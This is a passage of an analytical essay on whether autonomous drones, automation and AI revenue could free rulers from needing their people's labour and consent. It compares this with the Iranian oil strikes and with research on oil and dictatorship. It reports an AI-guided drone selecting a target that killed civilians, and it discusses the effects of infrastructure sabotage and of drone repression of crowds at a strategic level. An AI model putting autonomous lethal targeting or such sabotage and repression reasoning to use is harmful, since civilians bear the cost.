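People steered most of the drones in these wars, but on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the AI, not a human commander, made the final decision to strike. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall first and exploded. These may be the first reported civilian deaths in the war from a fully AI-directed attack. Russia has not acknowledged the attack. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine has tested similar systems in Crimea.

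Experts told the newspaper that the Russian system was experimental. Russia and Ukraine had by then been at war for more than four years and had used millions of drones, so if a drone that decided on its own to strike was still an experiment, very few can have been in service. The system's targets, propane tanks, were also much easier to find than rebels, who can move and hide.

Investigators found a type of computer in the wreckage that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers may have supplied it. If a country under sanctions can get these computers, a rebel group with good smugglers probably can too. The software may be harder to get, though once it leaks anyone can copy it.

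Jamming is one of a government's best defences against drones. Autonomy could make it much less useful, and so restore some of the advantage that Myanmar's rebels lost. Autonomy would also help a government that has plenty of drones but few pilots it can trust. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues that the effect of autonomous systems on attack and defence will depend on how well they cope with interference, what they cost and who can get them. The same factors would probably decide whether they help governments or rebels more.

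Drone swarming technology was less advanced than the word "swarm" suggests. Experts distinguish between many drones flying together and drones that can adapt as a group when conditions change, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security website. In a Chinese test in 2022, dozens of drones found their own way through a bamboo forest, but nobody was trying to shoot them down.

### Drones over crowds

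Police began using drones against protesters well before autonomous weapons were ready. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. On 28 November 2026 Albanian police did the same in Tirana, where thousands were demanding the prime minister's resignation. Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) cites a journalist who saw drones drop six canisters each, collect six more from the roofs of ministries and return to the crowd. Some protesters threw stones and petrol bombs, and the police also used water cannon. Hospitals treated 61 people. The next day protesters marched on the government building again.

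In Istanbul that August, police used drones with sirens and loudspeakers to order people drinking in public to leave. The drones also had night vision and could follow vehicles automatically, according to Bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026).

Lethal autonomous policing would be much harder than these uses. Tear gas affects everyone nearby, so the police in Tirana didn't have to identify anyone. People on the roofs also loaded every canister. A machine that used lethal force selectively would have to tell a man with a petrol bomb from a man with a water bottle, through smoke and in a moving crowd. The evidence from Ukraine doesn't suggest that drones could do this reliably in 2026.

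But a government willing to kill indiscriminately doesn't need that ability. It could bomb a crowd with existing piloted drones, as Myanmar's army bombs villages. It would need only a few willing operators, and they wouldn't have to face the crowd. A ruler whose riot police are wavering may benefit more from this than from any improvement in AI.

Drones help unarmed protesters much less. Protesters can use them to film police violence, but if they start dropping explosives, they have begun an armed revolt and may lose the sympathy of soldiers who would have refused to shoot them.

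### Conditions that favour each side

Drones are most effective against people who are easy to see and have to stay in one place or move along a road. Early in an insurgency, these are mostly government forces, who sit in outposts and drive in convoys while the rebels hide. If the rebels do well, they have to hold towns, gather in larger units and cross open country to reach the capital, which exposes them too. Drones helped rebels capture the Myanmar army's outposts, and they helped Ethiopia's government stop the Tigrayans from taking Addis Ababa. Drones may therefore make it easier for rebels to start an insurgency but harder for them to win it, which would mean longer wars.

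Syria's rebels, who used drones in 2024, are an exception, but they were facing soldiers who had mostly stopped fighting.

Foreign supply gives governments an advantage in most wars, because states sell weapons to other states and can ask their neighbours to close a border. Rebels do better when a foreign power arms them or when traders can bring parts across a border that nobody controls. Like sanctuary, access to drones therefore depends on what neighbouring governments will allow.

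How much a government gains from drones also depends on the money and territory it starts with. A rich government with a compact country, its own factories and a loyal air force would probably gain much more than its opponents. A poor one with hundreds of isolated garrisons could easily lose more than it gained, at least until it found its own suppliers and jammers. Better AI would increase the rich government's advantage if effective swarms needed large factories and secure satellite links. If ordinary chips and copied software were enough, rebels would probably catch up within a few years, as Myanmar's army did with the rebels it was fighting.

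## Whether a government with robots would still need its people's work and consent

Sceptics argue that robots could hold a square or a mine, but that even a government that had defeated every rebel would still need taxes, work and everyday cooperation, so people who hated it could ruin it by withholding them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence explains much of why governments look after people at all. Even totalitarian governments need people to staff the security forces, and democracies also rely on most people to pay their taxes and obey the law voluntarily. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century. A general strike could do more damage than that share suggests, because most machines stop without people to run them.

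### The oil strikes that helped bring down the Shah

In 1978 the Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had a large, well-equipped army and firm American support. Mass demonstrations against him began that January. On 8 September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran and killed 79 people. Three weeks later the US Defense Intelligence Agency still expected the Shah to rule for another ten years. He left Iran in January 1979, and the monarchy fell on 11 February. Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, argues that the Shah had survived the demonstrations, but that strikes in the oil industry then paralysed the state.

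The first strike began at the Tehran refinery on the day of the shooting. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported that a walkout by 37,000 workers initially cut production from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, costing the government about $60 million a day. That wave of strikes faded in late November, but the workers began again in December, this time demanding that the Shah go. The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage; Oil Revenues Fall Substantially* (1978) put the immediate loss from a new slowdown that month at 2 million barrels a day, a third of normal output.

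Force did not restore Iran's oil production. According to Jafari, in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, soldiers made people in two oilfields work at bayonet point, but by mid-December those workers had gone on strike too. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 oil workers quit. By early January Iran needed about 960,000 barrels a day for domestic use, almost four times what it was producing, and the ministries and the army ran short of fuel.

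The strikes worked partly because a small number of workers could do a lot of damage. The oil industry supplied most of the government's money but employed only about 80,000 people, or 160,000 counting subcontractors' staff. The government was their employer, so complaints about pay and housing easily turned into political demands. Elected strike committees helped the workers resume striking after the November lull.

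A long strike also hurts its supporters, and that winter Iranians were queuing for fuel to heat their homes. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, set up a committee that persuaded some strikers to return to work and produce fuel for domestic use. By late January, Jafari writes, the committee was supervising almost the whole industry and issuing export permits.

Jafari, who studies oil workers, may give them too much credit for the fall of the Shah's government. Airline staff and many others also went on strike, the Shah was seriously ill, and the government finally fell when the generals declared the army neutral. A robot army would not have declared itself neutral, but the oil strike would still have left it short of fuel unless robots could also have run the refineries.

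Governments can make such strikes harder without automation. The Middle East Forum, an American think tank that opposes the Islamic Republic, argues in *Why Iran's Oil Workers Have Not Struck* that Iran's present rulers learned from 1979. They have divided the oil workforce, and they cut communications between sites and send security forces to contain stoppages before production falls.

### AI income and oil income

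The Shah had oil, so he didn't need most Iranians' taxes, but he was vulnerable because he needed people to pump it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could give rulers an income like oil without that vulnerability.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments invest in people because people produce taxable wealth and can threaten a government's hold on power. A government that lives on oil or minerals has less reason to build schools, since it earns little from educated citizens. Researchers call the resulting poverty and bad government the resource curse. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from a few AI companies and would have just as little reason to invest in its people. The paper suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in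 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI won't run out, will keep improving, and could eventually replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common only for the last two hundred. Garfinkel draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they would lose little by it and fear what would happen if they refused. Industry encouraged democracy in both ways. Voters can divide up a landowner's estate more easily than a car factory, so industrialists had less to fear from elections. Industry also brought workers together in cities,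 where they could strike and form crowds. Automation could undo both changes, because strikes would no longer matter and a large population living on welfare might vote to take much more from the rich. Garfinkel thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not, but warns against trusting any of these theories too much.

The comparison with oil is incomplete because oil and AI have different buyers. Oil states sell to foreigners, so they can stay rich while their own people are poor. A domestic AI company sells largely to businesses that serve ordinary customers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the US economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade with one another and leave everyone else out. That would be possible only once machines do nearly everything. Most countries also have no leading AI company to tax. Their governments would have to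 buy AI from abroad, making it an expense and leaving them dependent on the supplier.

Not all oil states neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which made some rulers, including Oman's, share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this would happen with advanced AI, because surveillance and drones could remove the threat. Their argument about income therefore partly depends on those technologies working as well as enthusiasts hope.

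### What oil has done for autocrats

Researchers have studied oil and dictatorship for decades, so the comparison can be tested. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. In his data from 1960 to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. He also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil harmed democracy enough to matter.

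The main challenge came from *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), which argued that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as their history or culture. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross think this happened because governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. This fits Drago and Laine's theory, because oil began to protect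 dictators about when more of the money began to reach them. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove the connection.

The effect is modest. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 100, about $2,600 more in oil income per person lowered a country's score by about one point over five years. Dating the change to 1984 instead of 1980 raises the figure to 4.7 points. Oil explained only about 3 percent of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. Andersen and Ross believe these models understate the effect because they include democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm. Oil money has improved dictators' odds of staying in power but hasn't guaranteed it. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had plenty of it, and rebels with NATO air support still overthrew him in 2011.

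Researchers still dispute whether oil is the cause. Bad government might lead countries to depend on oil, instead of the other way round. Ross answers that companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should hide a resource curse rather than create the appearance of one. Some critics argue that the pattern is not global and comes from events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa. This objection is more troublesome because most of the countries with a great deal of oil and no move to democracy are in that region, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

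Oil may also protect dictators mainly from rival autocrats. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that it lowered the risk of a rival autocratic group taking over, but did not make democratisation less likely. It also raised military spending, which may have kept officers from staging coups. If they are right, oil helps rulers pay the people they need most, but it is weaker evidence on whether a ruler with his own income could ignore everyone else.

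### How much would have to run without people

A ruler could escape the threat of a general strike by automating only the parts of the economy that pay for and supply the forces protecting him.

Suppose the country of 50 million produces $10,000 worth of goods and services per person each year, or $500 billion in total. At Todd's higher rate, robots doing the work of a million guards would cost $32 billion a year, or about 6 percent of the country's output. At the lower rate they would cost under half a percent, and one large automated mine might earn that much. The ruler could then let much of the rest of the economy collapse, as long as foreigners bought what the mine produced and sold him spare parts.

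No government in late 2026 was close to being able to do without its people's work. AI could do much office work and programming, so a strike by clerks would probably have hurt less than it once would have. But people still drove most of the lorries, repaired the power lines and ran the mines, and robots failed at most household chores. A strike by electricians, dockers and drivers could have stopped any rich country's economy within weeks. Governments of rich countries also still got most of their revenue from taxes on people's pay and spending.

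Partial automation might give the remaining workers more power. If the country had 20 million workers and machines took over 99 percent of their work, 200,000 people would still have jobs that the machines couldn't do. That is more than five times the number of workers whose walkout initially cut Iran's oil production by three-quarters. But a ruler could pay 200,000 people very well and choose them for their loyalty, which he couldn't do with 20 million.

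### Sabotage

People can still damage the machines that replaced them, even if they no longer have jobs from which to strike. An automated economy would depend heavily on electricity, computing and transport, some of which are easier to attack than others.

Data centres are the easiest to protect because they are compact enough for a government to fence and guard. They still need power and communications from outside, though backup generators can keep them running for a while. Power grids and railways are much harder to guard because they stretch across the whole country. In Mali, JNIM's attacks on fuel tankers forced the schools to close even though the government had armed drones.

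Cheap machines would make infrastructure easier to guard. A government that kept one drone in the air for every ten kilometres of a 20,000-kilometre power grid would need 2,000 flying at a time, or 8,000 in all if each spent three-quarters of its time charging or under repair. A government with 250,000 police robots could afford that, though a drone that spots a saboteur may not be able to stop the damage.

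How quickly a government can repair its infrastructure probably matters as much as how well it guards it. Since October 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system with far more explosives than any group of saboteurs could obtain. The attacks have caused long blackouts, but repair crews have repeatedly restored power. Those crews wanted their country to survive, whereas a hated government would need crews it could trust or robots able to do the work. Repairing damaged equipment outdoors was among the jobs robots did worst in 2026.

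Hackers might do damage remotely. It isn't clear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but a government with the best AI would presumably protect its own systems first and leave civilian ones more exposed.

Sabotage is less effective than a strike. Attacking the power grid harms the hospitals and homes that share it, which may turn people against the rebels, and a ruler can give his bases and data centres their own power stations. Iran's strikers could keep homes supplied while denying the government its export income, but saboteurs can seldom be so precise. They might make a mine or a factory unprofitable for years and still be unable to replace the government.

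### Whether a ruler would spare people he didn't need

A ruler who needs workers has a practical reason not to kill, starve or expel them. With enough machines, he might lose that reason. He could then empty the land around a mine instead of winning over the people who lived there. Sceptics allow this as the one exception to their view. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that machines could remove.

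A government's economic need for people has never reliably protected them. Nazi Germany murdered Jewish workers while it was desperately short of labour. The Khmer Rouge, whose economy ran on manual farm work, killed or starved to death roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's population in under four years, and lost power only when Vietnam invaded. Governments also support many people who will never earn them anything, including pensioners and people too ill to work, so a ruler who didn't need his people wouldn't necessarily want them dead.

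Keeping them alive might also cost him very little. Spending $3 a day on each of 50 million people would come to about $55 billion a year, or 11 percent of the $500 billion economy. If automation made the economy ten times as large, it would be about 1 percent. Even a selfish ruler might pay that to avoid trouble, but the people would then depend on his goodwill and that of his successors.

Other restraints would remain for a time. The ruler's technicians and commanders would have relatives among the population and might turn on him if he threatened those relatives. Foreign governments could cut off trade or send weapons to his opponents, though a ruler with nuclear weapons and his own factories would have less to fear from them. People who expected to die anyway would have nothing to lose by fighting. AI systems might refuse to take part in a massacre if their developers had built them to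 refuse and the government had not retrained them.

Democratic institutions that existed before automation might offer better protection. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund now worth over $300,000 a person. That fits the evidence that oil entrenches dictatorships but does little harm to democracies. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its politicians never had to share the money with people who had lost all three kinds of influence.
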